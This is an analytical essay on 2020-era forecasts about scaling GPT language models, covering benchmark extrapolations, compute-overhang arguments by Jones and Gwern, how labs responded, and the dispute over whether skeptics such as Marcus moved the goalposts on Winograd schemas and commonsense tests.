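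On a sigmoid, a given percentage fall in loss always multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by the same factor. Here the loss fell by 18% and the odds rose about fourfold, from 0.66 to 2.6.

PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens, is a test of the projection. The formulas imply its loss would be about 1.52 on the same text, a further fall of 16%. The odds should then rise to about 8.5, which is 0.89 on the common scale, or 92% accuracy. PaLM scored 83.8%, below both this projection and the 100% that a straight line would have predicted.

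#### What it would cost

Finnveden assumed that a dollar bought 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. At that price, training GPT-3 would have cost about $1.3 million, much less than Gwern's figure of $5 million. $1 billion would buy about 760 times as much compute as GPT-3's training used.

He thought near-perfect scores across the benchmarks would require at least a thousand times as much compute, at a cost of around $1 billion. He thought developers would probably reach those scores with 100,000 to a million times as much, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. Better algorithms might bring that down to $10–100 billion, and cheaper hardware over the next five to ten years to $1–10 billion.

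Using such models would also be expensive. At the price OpenAI charged for GPT-3 in 2020, a model about 180 times larger would cost one cent for every word it read or wrote. Finnveden noted that this is about the same as paying someone $10 an hour to read or write 15 words a minute. Developers might also run short of text, since the largest public collection held slightly less than a trillion words. He thought they could find at least ten times as much in books, other web pages and private data such as email.

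Finnveden did not equate near-perfect benchmark scores with AGI. Models often do well on a benchmark by exploiting statistical quirks in its questions, and none of these benchmarks tested long-term planning or original science. He expected that a model that mastered them all from a few examples would make it fairly easy to automate a lot of customer service, personal assistance and routine research help. He thought such a model probably couldn't do most economically valuable work.

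He also criticized Gwern's extrapolation to human-level performance. Gwern had started from GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, and assumed that they would improve only as fast as general text prediction, although they had been improving much faster. This made human-level performance look further away than it should. Gwern had also ignored the point at which the scaling formulas contradict each other, which made human-level performance look closer than it should.

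### How the benchmark forecasts did

The first good test came with PaLM, which Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, announced on April 4, 2022. Finnveden added its scores to his chart two days later in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*. On average, PaLM was almost exactly on the sigmoid trend:

| Compared with the projection | Categories |
|---|---|
| Above | SuperGLUE |
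| About as expected | Common sense, reading comprehension |
| Below | Sentence and story completion (including HellaSwag), pronoun puzzles, factual questions |

Finnveden did not consider the average very meaningful, because it depends on how one weights the categories. The projection also did not account for two years of improvements in training methods, which Google could use. Allowing for those improvements, he thought PaLM was probably below trend.

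His 2023 update added GPT-4. OpenAI had not published its size, so he relied on Epoch AI's estimate that training it took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 64 times GPT-3's total. OpenAI had reported results on only four of the more than twenty benchmarks he had used. GPT-4 did better than projected on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, and as expected on HellaSwag. It did worse than projected on pronoun puzzles and on DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic. The average was again on trend. This is a weak test, since the four benchmarks were nearly solved and GPT-4 had received further training after pretraining.

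Still, PaLM's scores were close to curves fitted only to GPT-3 and its smaller versions, and GPT-4's were close to curves fitted to those models and PaLM. That is a better record than most forecasts in this debate have. It supports the modest claim that average benchmark scores improve predictably with scale, although predictions for single benchmarks such as HellaSwag could be off by eight points or more.

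DeepMind's Chinchilla laws, also published in 2022, changed the conversion from loss to compute. They showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Developers could now reach a given loss with less compute, so the benchmark scores Finnveden had projected would take less compute too.

The Chinchilla scaling laws made AGI look closer under one forecasting method but further away under the main model in an influential draft report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Her model estimated how many parameters a network would need to match a person, based partly on the brain, and then calculated the compute needed to train a network that large. The Chinchilla laws call for much more text at any given size. When Finnveden put the new figures into his copy of the model, the median estimate of the compute required rose by a factor of about 300.

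The three posts were fairly well received, though less so each time. The page that collects them, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2023), lists 112 points for the original, 85 for the PaLM update and 57 for the last post. LessWrong gives some users' votes more weight than others', so fewer people voted than these totals suggest. The original was also useful to other forecasters, and more than twenty of their later posts and comments link to it. One reader wrote that everyone had stared at OpenAI's graphs and imagined extending them, and that Finnveden "actually did it".

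### Dates for transformative AI

*10/50/90% chance of GPT-N Transformative AI?* asked for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of transformative AI. It told people to assume what orthonormal had called possible: that GPT-6 or GPT-7 might be enough, and that companies would build models 100 times larger than GPT-3 within months.

One reply gave the years 2024, 2030 and 2040. In its middle scenario, companies would have fully automated call centers and other simple office work by the end of 2023. In 2024, someone would unveil a model with 100 trillion parameters that could write new mathematical proofs, and by 2030 the world economy would be growing by 30% to 40% a year. Call centers still had human staff after 2023, and no company has announced a model of that size. AI systems did later write new mathematical proofs, but with the help of training methods that were not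 in the scenario.

The same person estimated that training the 100-trillion-parameter model would take about 1,000 times GPT-3's compute. They cited the finding that the best model size grows fivefold for every tenfold increase in compute. By that rule, a 500-fold increase in size takes about 7,300 times the compute, so the estimate was too low by a factor of about seven.

Another reply gave 2021, 2022 and 2025. Someone objected that giving 90% for 2025 left less than a 10% chance for everything that could cause a delay, including engineering problems, a chip shortage, a war, or the scaling hypothesis being false. The objector gave the hypothesis itself only about a 50% chance of being true. The forecaster answered that the 90% was conditional on the question's two assumptions. One of those assumptions failed, since PaLM, almost two years later, had only three times as many parameters as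 GPT-3. The forecast was therefore never properly tested, and anyone who repeated "90% by 2025" without the conditions misstated it.

The models' names can't settle the matter either, because OpenAI's version numbers don't imply a hundredfold increase in size. If each generation were 100 times larger than the last, GPT-6 would have 175 quadrillion parameters, almost 900 times Finnveden's figure for the synapses in a human brain, but a model called GPT-6 could be far smaller. One reply's definition of transformative AI started at a tripling of world economic growth, which has not happened.

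Speculation about who would build the next model was no more accurate. A commenter on *Predictions for GPT-N* expected a large company other than OpenAI to release a successor with one to five trillion parameters before the end of 2020, with public access for developers, but declined to bet on it. No such model appeared by then.

### What GPT-4 would be unable to do

In the 2021 thread *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?*, a LessWrong user asked people to name specific failures in advance. Naming specific failures is a harder test for both sides than predicting an average score. Another thread with a similar question, *What's the least impressive thing GPT-4 won't be able to do*, followed in August 2022.

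| Forecast about GPT-4 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| It would be surprising if it multiplied five- or six-digit numbers with over 90% accuracy | Correct when it worked without a calculator |
| It will not play Go better than AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's specialized program | Correct |
| It will fail more than half the end-of-chapter questions in school science textbooks, and nearly all that require combining ideas | Almost certainly wrong |
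| It will not be able to direct a robot to make tea in a kitchen | Not a fair test, because OpenAI did not train it to control robots |
| It will not learn a new board game from written rules as well as an average beginner (90% confidence, 2022) | Hard to score without human beginners playing the same game |

The textbook forecast was the boldest, and the forecaster thought a language model would not understand physics. The forecaster wanted written answers, such as an explanation of whether you would weigh the same on the Sun as on Earth. ARC uses multiple-choice questions, so GPT-4's high score on it does not exactly match the forecast's terms. The forecaster also assumed that the textbooks' questions would not be in the training data, which outsiders could not check. But GPT-4 could explain such answers well, and the forecaster had expected a success rate of about 1% on the harder questions.

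The multiplication forecast was right about GPT-4, but the reasoning given for it now looks weaker. One commenter assumed that each tenfold increase in size would triple a model's accuracy, and calculated that five-digit multiplication might need 400 trillion parameters. Another user doubted the whole forecast because developers could generate unlimited correct examples to train on. Developers have since found ways to get the right answer with less compute, such as letting the model call a calculator or write out its working.

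In a similar calculation about chess, the user inferred ability directly from loss. A version of GPT-2 retrained on 2.8 million games had made illegal moves about 10% of the time. Under the scaling law, a GPT-4 117 times larger than GPT-3 would have about half of GPT-2's loss, so the user halved the illegal-move rate to 5%. The user admitted that this assumed the improvement in predicting text would carry over directly to chess, and suspected that the supply of recorded games might matter more.

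The person who asked the question in the 2021 thread defined GPT-4 as a model that OpenAI released before the end of 2022 with at least ten times GPT-3's parameters. No model met this definition. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and did not disclose its size.

In *GPT-4 prediction*, written between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, nostalgebraist explained that such lists are hard to get right because models do not gain abilities in the order people would find natural. GPT-3 needed more scale to learn simple arithmetic than to translate skillfully between many pairs of languages, and neither it nor ChatGPT could read Morse code. He predicted in the post's full title that GPT-4 "won't be very useful", but programmers, students and office workers were soon using it daily.

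## The argument that much larger models were already affordable

Most forecasts made in 2020 assumed that somebody would pay for models far larger than GPT-3. In *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, Andy Jones argued that several companies could already afford to. Jones used "overhang" to mean a period when people could build transformative AI but don't, because nobody has realized it is possible. In a hardware overhang, the unused resource is computing power, so AI abilities could improve suddenly once somebody decides to use it. Jones expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months".

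### The budget and the price of compute

Jones put the cost of GPT-3's compute at $5 million and guessed that staff had cost another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment. Jones rounded the total for all three to $100 billion, so a billion-dollar training run would take 1% of it. The self-driving car company Waymo was already raising $2 billion at a time for a product that Jones thought was much further from market.

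He then estimated how cheap compute could get. The $5 million estimate was based on Nvidia V100 chips that cost $10,000 each and perform 30 trillion operations per second. If a buyer spreads that price over a year, a petaflop/s-day costs 10,000/(0.03 × 365), or about $900, which Jones rounded up to $1,000. But this speed left out the chip's tensor cores, circuits that speed up the arithmetic neural networks use. Jones also blamed Nvidia's control of the cloud market for inflating the price tenfold. By his figures, a $1,000 gaming card could perform 125 trillion operations per second with its tensor cores. At that price and speed, a petaflop/s-day costs about $22, which he rounded to $25.

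| Price per petaflop/s-day | GPT-3 | 100 times GPT-3 | 1,000 times GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $3.6 million | $364 million | $3.6 billion |
| $25 | $91,000 | $9.1 million | $91 million |

Jones considered $25 a lower bound because he suspected somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner if compute had been that cheap. His main estimate was that $1 billion would buy a model 1,000 times larger than GPT-3, which implies a price of about $275.

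That was probably too optimistic. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 set of case studies, estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a range of $5 million to $33 million. Including experiments and failed attempts, the total was about $49 million. One of Jones's readers had pointed out that researchers train a model many times to find good settings. Gwern replied that OpenAI had trained the full-size GPT-3 only once, and had decided that a second run to fix a flaw in the data would cost too much. Both were right, since the experiments before that run also cost money.

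If GPT-3 cost $12 million, a run 100 times larger would have cost $1.2 billion, only about 1% of what the three companies spent each year. A run 1,000 times larger would have cost $12 billion, too much for any company to treat as an experiment.

### What else could have stopped a larger run

Jones also considered limits that money alone would not remove. One was the scaling law, which Kaplan and colleagues expected to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, far less than the 364,000 that a run 100 times larger than GPT-3's would use. Jones wondered whether the limit applied only to the 1,024-token passages in their experiments, but thought it more likely that he was misunderstanding something.

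One commenter argued that GPT-3 had nearly reached the limit and that the real constraint on larger models was data, not compute. Gwern thought the breakdown might not come until a million petaflop/s-days, and suspected that GPT-3's longer, 2,048-token passages had pushed the breakdown further away. The Chinchilla laws later supported the commenter's emphasis on data, but progress did not stop where Jones feared it might. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 used about 230,000 petaflop/s-days, 23 times the supposed limit, and it was much more capable than GPT-3.

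#### How much text a larger model would need

Jones assumed the amount of training text should grow with the square root of compute. The square root of 1,000 is about 32, and GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so a run with 1,000 times the compute would need about 9.5 trillion. Jones rounded this to 10 trillion. He thought developers could find that much text, because the world's 130 million books alone contain more than 10 trillion words. That would be about 77,000 words per book, which is plausible, but a developer would still have to obtain and scan the books.

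Other rules give very different answers:

| Rule for dividing compute between model size and text | Tokens for 1,000 times GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues: about twice the text for every tenfold increase in compute | 2.4 trillion |
| Jones: text grows with the square root of compute | 9.5 trillion |
| Chinchilla: about 20 tokens per parameter | 32 trillion |

Under the Chinchilla rule, the model would have about 1.6 trillion parameters. Jones's estimate was therefore too low by a factor of about three, but it was closer than an estimate based on the standard advice of 2020 would have been.

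#### Chips and networks

Training GPT-3 took the equivalent of about 500 V100s running for a year. Jones estimated that this many chips made up 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centers. A project 100 times larger would therefore use up a quarter's sales, and several at once could exhaust the supply. Nvidia could make more chips, but was unlikely to do so within months. The limited supply was a serious problem for Jones's schedule, but not for his claim that companies could afford the models.

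A project 1,000 times larger would also have to connect 500,000 chips instead of 500. Jones admitted he knew too little about distributed training to judge how hard this would be. He thought engineers could design algorithms to get around slow connections, but testing them might take longer than a few months. He said the same about giving models longer passages to read. In a standard transformer, comparing every token with every other takes about a hundred times as much work when the passage is ten times as long.

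#### Running costs

Jones estimated that GPT-3 could write 500 pages for a dollar. He multiplied the cost by 1,000 and got $2 a page for the larger model, which he still considered cheap. But the cost of running a model depends on how many parameters it has, not on the compute used to train it. By Jones's rule for data, the larger model would have only about 32 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and cost about 6 cents a page.

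Gwern thought these low running costs made the overhang more dangerous. Running a model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it, so the compute used to train GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens would be enough to run it on about 900 billion. Anyone with enough hardware to train an AGI could then run a great many copies of it.

One reader found the high cost of training reassuring, because it meant that an AI could not quickly retrain itself. Gwern replied that it wouldn't have to, because it could learn from examples in its prompt, and its developers could train much smaller models to imitate it.

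Jones's one economic worry was that if many companies trained similar models, competition might reduce their profits to almost nothing, since trained models lacked the legal protection that drug companies have for new drugs. He thought companies would still make enough from replacing systems that relied on human labor. If a thousandfold increase produced a model that was clearly better than people at a wide range of economic activities, he thought investment might eventually reach $1 trillion. Otherwise, he expected progress to slow to the pace of hardware improvements, leaving the world with something that was "merely HyperGoogle".

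### Gwern on why rivals held back

A reader asked why Google, whose researchers had invented the transformer, had not already trained a model like this privately. Gwern agreed with Jones that Google could afford it, and thought the budgets needed were trivial compared with what companies spent on projects such as Waymo. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which contains an expanded version of his reply, he wrote that the limiting factor was "less hardware than human".

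According to Gwern, Google Brain, one of Google's two main AI laboratories, was too focused on short-term products to make such a speculative investment. DeepMind, the other, expected to build AGI one module at a time and had Google's income behind it, so it felt no need to bet everything on one idea. OpenAI could not outspend DeepMind on DeepMind's own approach, so it had less to lose by betting on scale. Gwern thought rivals could copy OpenAI fairly easily but lacked "the courage of their convictions". He considered it unlikely that many organizations would change their approach to research, let alone start an arms race.

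Jones and Gwern agreed about the hardware but disagreed about how hard it would be for institutions to change their thinking. Jones wrote that executives only had to stop seeing language models as blue-sky research and start thinking about when they would become profitable. Gwern thought this change was the main obstacle.

Other readers defended Google's caution. One doubted that GPT-3 would be worth its cost for a job like predicting text in Gmail, and suspected that Google's researchers were sensibly looking for better architectures first. Gwern suggested using GPT-3 to improve search and advertising, where he thought even modest gains could be worth billions. Someone else pointed out that Google already used BERT, a much smaller model, in search.

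Another reader asked whether there was at least a 30% chance that Google was right not to invest. The reply was that there might well be, but that a 70% chance of being first with a trillion-dollar technology would still easily justify spending a billion dollars. That reasoning holds if the 70% estimate is right, but the evidence for the estimate was weak. When somebody asked Jones to support his claim that GPT-3 had "obvious, immediate, transformative economic value", the answers pointed to OpenAI's website and a collection of demonstrations. Some of what Gwern called a lack of conviction may have been a reasonable response to how little anyone knew about GPT-3's commercial value.

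In another LessWrong thread that August, a commenter argued that Google and its peers did not have to believe in the scaling hypothesis to keep building larger models. Larger models performed better, so the companies would keep enlarging them one paper at a time and end up at most a few years behind OpenAI. Gwern replied that a few years could decide who reached AGI first.

### What the companies did

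For several months, Gwern seemed to be right. In late October 2020, he noted that nobody had announced a model even larger than Turing-NLG, a Microsoft model with 17 billion parameters that was older than GPT-3. (He left out sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.)

Nine months after Jones's post, a reader pointed out that no publicly known project had come close to using 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones agreed, called his post "pretty 'shrill'" and regretted not making more precise predictions. GPT-3 had led him to move into AI safety work, and he had wrongly assumed that other people were reacting about as strongly. He still thought companies could afford vastly larger projects, but persuading the people who controlled the budgets was "apparently much harder than I thought". Gwern had made essentially the same point. Jones added that he was not unhappy about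 it.

Jones now took 18 months as the upper limit for "timelines measured in months", which gave companies until January 2022. He thought somebody might still reveal a model ten times larger than GPT-3 in that time, but that a hundredfold increase was very unlikely. Nobody announced a model with ten times GPT-3's compute by then:

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute compared with GPT-3 |
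|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.6 times |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.9 times |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 8 times |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | About 65 times (estimate) |

DeepMind reacted to GPT-3 faster than it appeared from the announcement dates. According to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, and then delayed publication by about nine months. When Gwern checked for rivals that October, DeepMind was weeks away from training a model better than GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, later said DeepMind had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 came out, though GPT-3 gave the work "an organizational push". Gwern had therefore underestimated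 DeepMind's interest, which outsiders had no way of knowing about.

Rethink Priorities otherwise supports his explanation. It concludes that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power for a model like GPT-3. They held back because they did not yet see how useful such models were, or how predictably they improved with scale. Smaller organizations did lack compute, and no one completed a deliberate replication of GPT-3 until May 2022. Meta's version, OPT-175B, cost about $1.7 million to train, a seventh of the estimate for the original. Falling costs gave companies that doubted the value of a giant model a good reason to wait.

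In 2022 a reader asked Gwern whether he had changed his mind about the other laboratories. He said that DeepMind and Google Brain had "moved enormously towards scaling" since May 2020, DeepMind fairly quickly and Google Brain somewhat more slowly. He thought Facebook's researchers were reluctantly moving the same way, while their chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, kept dismissing the idea. Gwern added that he hadn't really expected anything else, which is hard to reconcile with his 2020 claim that OpenAI's rivals were too set in their ways to try to overtake it until it was too late.

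In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in May 2022, Gwern expected $10 million training runs to become increasingly ordinary. That was a hundredth of what Jones had thought plausible two years earlier. Among the things that might interrupt scaling, Gwern worried most about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which could destroy the factories that make the most advanced chips and set progress back by several years.

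### How fast training compute has grown

GPT-4 was the first well-known model to come near the lower end of Jones's range of 100 to 1,000 times GPT-3's compute. OpenAI released it 32 months after his post, although he had expected much larger companies to overtake OpenAI. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) estimates that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as its predecessor.

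Forethought also cites an estimate by Epoch AI that training compute has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest models would have reached Jones's lower figure, a hundredfold increase over GPT-3, in late 2023 and his upper figure, a thousandfold increase, in mid-2025. Jones was therefore roughly right about how much larger models could become at a price companies would pay, but the growth took years rather than the months he expected.

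Better methods shortened the wait by reducing the compute needed for a given result, which Epoch AI estimated fell by a factor of about three each year. If that rate held between the releases of GPT-3 and GPT-4, a result in 2023 took about 1/21 of the compute it had needed in 2020. GPT-4 used 65 times as much compute as GPT-3, so matching it with 2020 methods would have taken about 1,400 times GPT-3's compute, which is above the top of Jones's range.

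Companies could afford the compute, but that does not mean it was a good use of money. Forethought points out that halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute, and that most fields would consider a method a failure if it needed 70 times the resources for each visible improvement. On its account, people such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei were impressed anyway because there was so much room to spend more. A large company could afford a model that cost thousands of times as much as any earlier experiment, and the possible benefits were enormous. Jones makes the same argument, which depends on how valuable the resulting models turn out to be.

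### Whether such posts could start a race

When a reader offered to share Gwern's comment on Reddit and Hacker News, another reader objected that it was "essentially a persuasive essay for why other groups should compete" with OpenAI, which this reader considered more altruistic than most AI laboratories. The objection is strongest if Gwern was right that companies already had the money and hardware and lacked only conviction, because the comment could then persuade them to compete. Gwern's essay quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that the only secret of the atomic bomb worth keeping had been that it was possible.

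One commenter replied that any technology executive could see that a competitor had something valuable, especially now that OpenAI was letting people try GPT-3. Another was less sure that executives would act on it, because carmakers could have decided at any time in the previous 15 years that the future was electric, yet they had been slow to switch.

LessWrong's moderators chose to feature the post, which sent it to many more readers. The moderator who announced the decision had worried about encouraging companies to scale up without concern for safety, and gave several reasons for going ahead:

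- Open discussion of an overhang would help people coordinate if there was one.
- Many people in machine learning already held Jones's view, so the post would not change much.
- It put more emphasis on safety than a later post on the subject probably would.
- It had already spread on Hacker News, and featuring it would mostly reach people who cared about safety.

The second reason conflicts with Gwern's comment that most researchers outside OpenAI rejected the scaling hypothesis. The same moderator praised that comment for explaining the field. The last reason is more convincing, because the moderators could not have withdrawn a post that was already circulating widely.

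There is little sign that either writer influenced a company's budget. Jones concluded that the people with the money were hard to persuade. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, had predicted in an internal Google memo that language models would come to use most of the world's computing power, but according to the newsletter SemiAnalysis, the key decision-makers mostly ignored the memo or even laughed at it.

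OpenAI's own publicity seems to have mattered much more. Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the biggest factor that sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated compute and free software. Most of that publicity came after users began posting demonstrations on Twitter. Rethink Priorities also estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers, another group would have taken about six months longer to discover the scaling laws or build a model as capable as GPT-3, with a range of one to 18 months.

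Gwern had asked in 2020 whether any organization would treat GPT-3 as a "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States into a space race. In later notes to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he said ChatGPT had played that role by panicking the tech giants into dropping their caution. He attributed its effect to a somewhat improved model and a more convenient website. If he is right, a popular product, rather than an argument about loss curves, finally persuaded executives.

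### Later arguments about overhangs

People soon used the idea of an overhang to argue about policy. In 2020 a LessWrong commenter defended OpenAI's rapid scaling, arguing that spending as much as possible on compute now would leave less room for a sudden jump later. Someone else asked what would happen if OpenAI reached AGI while it was using up the overhang. The commenter's defense works only if returns diminish before anyone reaches AGI. By the same reasoning, a pause in training could be dangerous, because chips would keep improving and developers could make a larger leap once the pause ended.

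The word "overhang" caused confusion because people used it for several things. In 2021 Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had used up only the overhang in ordinary corporate research budgets. He listed others that remained, including the steady fall in hardware prices, the savings from compressing a finished model, and the computers around the world that an AI might take over. A 2023 LessWrong post was titled *Taboo "compute overhang"*. On that site, to "taboo" a word is to stop using it and say what one means instead.

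The dispute continued in May 2024 with *Against "argument from overhang risk"*. In December 2025, *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* adapted Jones's title and applied the idea to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision.

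## The charge that skeptics move the goalposts

Gwern criticized academic experts even more harshly than OpenAI's rivals. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he wrote "all honor to the fanatics, shame and humiliation to the critics!" He said that eminent researchers had spent the mid-2010s predicting that deep learning would stall, and that few admitted their mistake when it didn't. When GPT-3 arrived, according to Gwern, they called it boring, claimed to have expected it, or found fault with the tests it had passed.

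He asked anyone who still gave AGI almost no chance of arriving in the next few decades, "Did you predict—in writing—capabilities like GPT-3?" He also asked which task or number would change their minds. He suspected that experts mainly wanted to defend the status quo, calm the public and stay respectable, and that they would have said the same things whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. He compared their tone to that of a 1940 *Scientific American* article, "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", which told readers not to lose sleep over the atomic bomb.

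In a footnote, Gwern accuses "people like" the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus of preparing excuses for why Winograd schemas, pronoun puzzles meant to test common sense, had never been a good measure of intelligence, "because intelligence, of course, is whatever AI can't do yet".

Gwern claims that the critics were wrong, that they changed their criteria after a model met them, and that their motives were bad. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

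### Whether the critics were wrong

Skeptics did move some of the goalposts. In 2012 the computer scientists Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern wrote that clever tricks with word order or groups of words "will not work" on Winograd schemas. In 2019 a language model got 90% of the schemas right.

Gwern does not name the experts he accuses of predicting failure from 2014 to 2016, so readers can't check how many there were or how confident they sounded. He names people who were right, including Hans Moravec, Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, but he chose them after the result was known. Most fields have a few people who believe in a neglected idea, and many of those ideas fail.

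Gwern holds himself to the standard he sets for others. He admits that he was highly skeptical of the scaling hypothesis when he became interested in AI in 2004. Shortly before GPT-3, he also suspected from other companies' models that the scaling curves were starting to bend.

### The Winograd schemas

The best-known schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large". "It" refers to the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A crude rule such as "pick the nearest noun" works on one sentence and fails on the other, so it scores about 50%, the same as guessing. People score around 95%.

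In 2018, two programs scored 57.1% and 63.7% on the standard set of 273 sentences. GPT-2 reached 70.7% in 2019, and by November of that year a model called RoBERTa, fine-tuned on thousands of similar puzzles, had reached 90.1%.

In April 2020, Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues wrote in *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* that the 2012 prediction "has been falsified" and called for more probing tests. The five authors included Marcus, as well as Davis and Morgenstern, who had made the prediction with Levesque. They were admitting a mistake in print, which Gwern complained experts rarely did. The review appeared a month before the GPT-3 paper, so GPT-3 cannot have prompted the admission. Gwern's footnote also mentions Google's T5, and that part is better supported, because the review discusses T5's score of 94.5% on a version of the test.

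Still, the test's creators declared it inadequate only after programs had beaten it, though others had warned them much earlier. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) quotes an email that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter sent Davis in February 2011. Hofstadter predicted that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". At a conference the next year, another researcher asked whether the creators would be convinced that a system was intelligent if it passed. The objection therefore came before the programs' success, but the people who first raised it were not the ones Gwern was accusing.

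A flawed test differs from a moved goalpost if there is some reason to reject the test other than that a machine has passed it. The 2022 paper gives several:

- In 2018, researchers found that simple word associations could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and someone has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs more often than trees.
- A 2021 study found that models did significantly worse once its authors corrected for lax scoring, leftover clues in the sentences, and knowledge leaking in from the training text.
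- The creators had assumed they could easily check whether a sentence met their own rules, and they couldn't.

The word associations explain very little of the success. Even if RoBERTa got all 37 of those sentences right, it must also have got about 89% of the others right. The 2021 study is stronger evidence, as is the point, already made in the 2020 review, that the winning systems had not shown they could reliably answer simple questions about stories or everyday situations. If a program passes a test of common sense but fails at other things that need common sense, the test is flawed. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion and compares the schemas to the Turing test, which machines could also exploit without human-level intelligence.

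The critics therefore changed their criterion, openly and for defensible reasons. But people who abandon every test a machine passes can usually find a defensible reason each time, so one case can't show whether the charge is true.

### What is known about motives

Gwern's argument about skeptics' motives relies mostly on their tone. He describes skeptics who speak in a "voice of authority", never give numbers, never change their minds, and will not say what would change them. Marcus fits this description poorly. By mid-2022 he had published probabilities, offered bets, and described a result that would make him admit he was wrong.

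In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), Marcus gave his reasons for criticizing the field. He thought current AI was technically inadequate and that its inadequacies were causing social problems, and he was not sure that AI's net contribution so far had been positive. People's stated reasons are not always their real ones, and well-known critics and enthusiasts both have reputations to protect, but Marcus's motives are not evidence about whether GPT-3 understands grape juice.

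### How Marcus and Davis tested GPT-2 and GPT-3

In January 2020, Marcus published a set of simple prompts that GPT-2 had completed badly. GPT-2 gave five as the total when another trophy was added to two on a table, and English as the fluent language of someone who grew up in Hamburg. Marcus described GPT-2 as an experiment testing John Locke's idea that the mind starts as a blank slate and learns everything from experience. He wrote that the experiment had failed so far and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

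That August, he and Davis tested GPT-3 for an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a bad cold accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice. GPT-3 had the person drink it, then wrote, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer discovers that his suit trousers are stained. GPT-3 had him wear a bathing suit to court, where a bailiff escorted him to the courtroom.

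Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis ran 157 tests using about 80 different prompts, and counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so they relied on someone who had it. They wrote the prompts to be difficult and discarded any that AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, completed sensibly. Because of this selection, the 45% failure rate doesn't show how often GPT-3 would fail on ordinary questions, but the tests did show that a determined critic could easily find absurd answers. That was enough to support their conclusion that nobody could trust what GPT-3 wrote.

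### Alexander runs the prompts again

In *My Bet* (June 2022), Alexander described what he saw as a repeating cycle. A company releases an impressive model, and somebody, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks it fails and says they require true intelligence. A year or two later a larger model does those tasks, and the critics find slightly harder ones. The bet was with a reader called Vitor, who doubted that image generators would soon stop confusing the details of complicated scenes. In 2025 Alexander declared that he had won.

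To support his account, Alexander gave an improved version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and six that the original GPT-3 had failed. In March 2023, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a LessWrong post, reported GPT-4's answers to the same fifteen prompts.

| Prompts | First result | GPT-3, June 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that GPT-2 failed | 0 | 5 to 7 | 9 |
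| Six that GPT-3 failed | 0 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Davis and Marcus's whole GPT-3 set | 45% | 50% | Not tested |

Alexander gave a range of 5 to 7 because some answers were debatable. The newer GPT-3 wrote that someone who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, speaks fluent Spanish. Alexander thought this was reasonable because Americans don't tell each other in English that they speak fluent English, and when he asked for the person's most likely first language, the model answered English. He was sometimes generous, accepting an answer in which the person from Hamburg speaks fluent German "but I am not a native speaker".

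The last row of the table comes from Davis and Marcus's *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022). They responded to Alexander by running their whole set again, pointing out that he had retested only the failures and so could detect improvement but not deterioration. In 2020, GPT-3 gave the correct answer, seven, for the number of frogs on a log after two of six leave and three join. The 2022 version gave five. Retesting only failures is also a problem because GPT-3's answers are partly random, so even an unchanged model would probably pass some of them at the second attempt.

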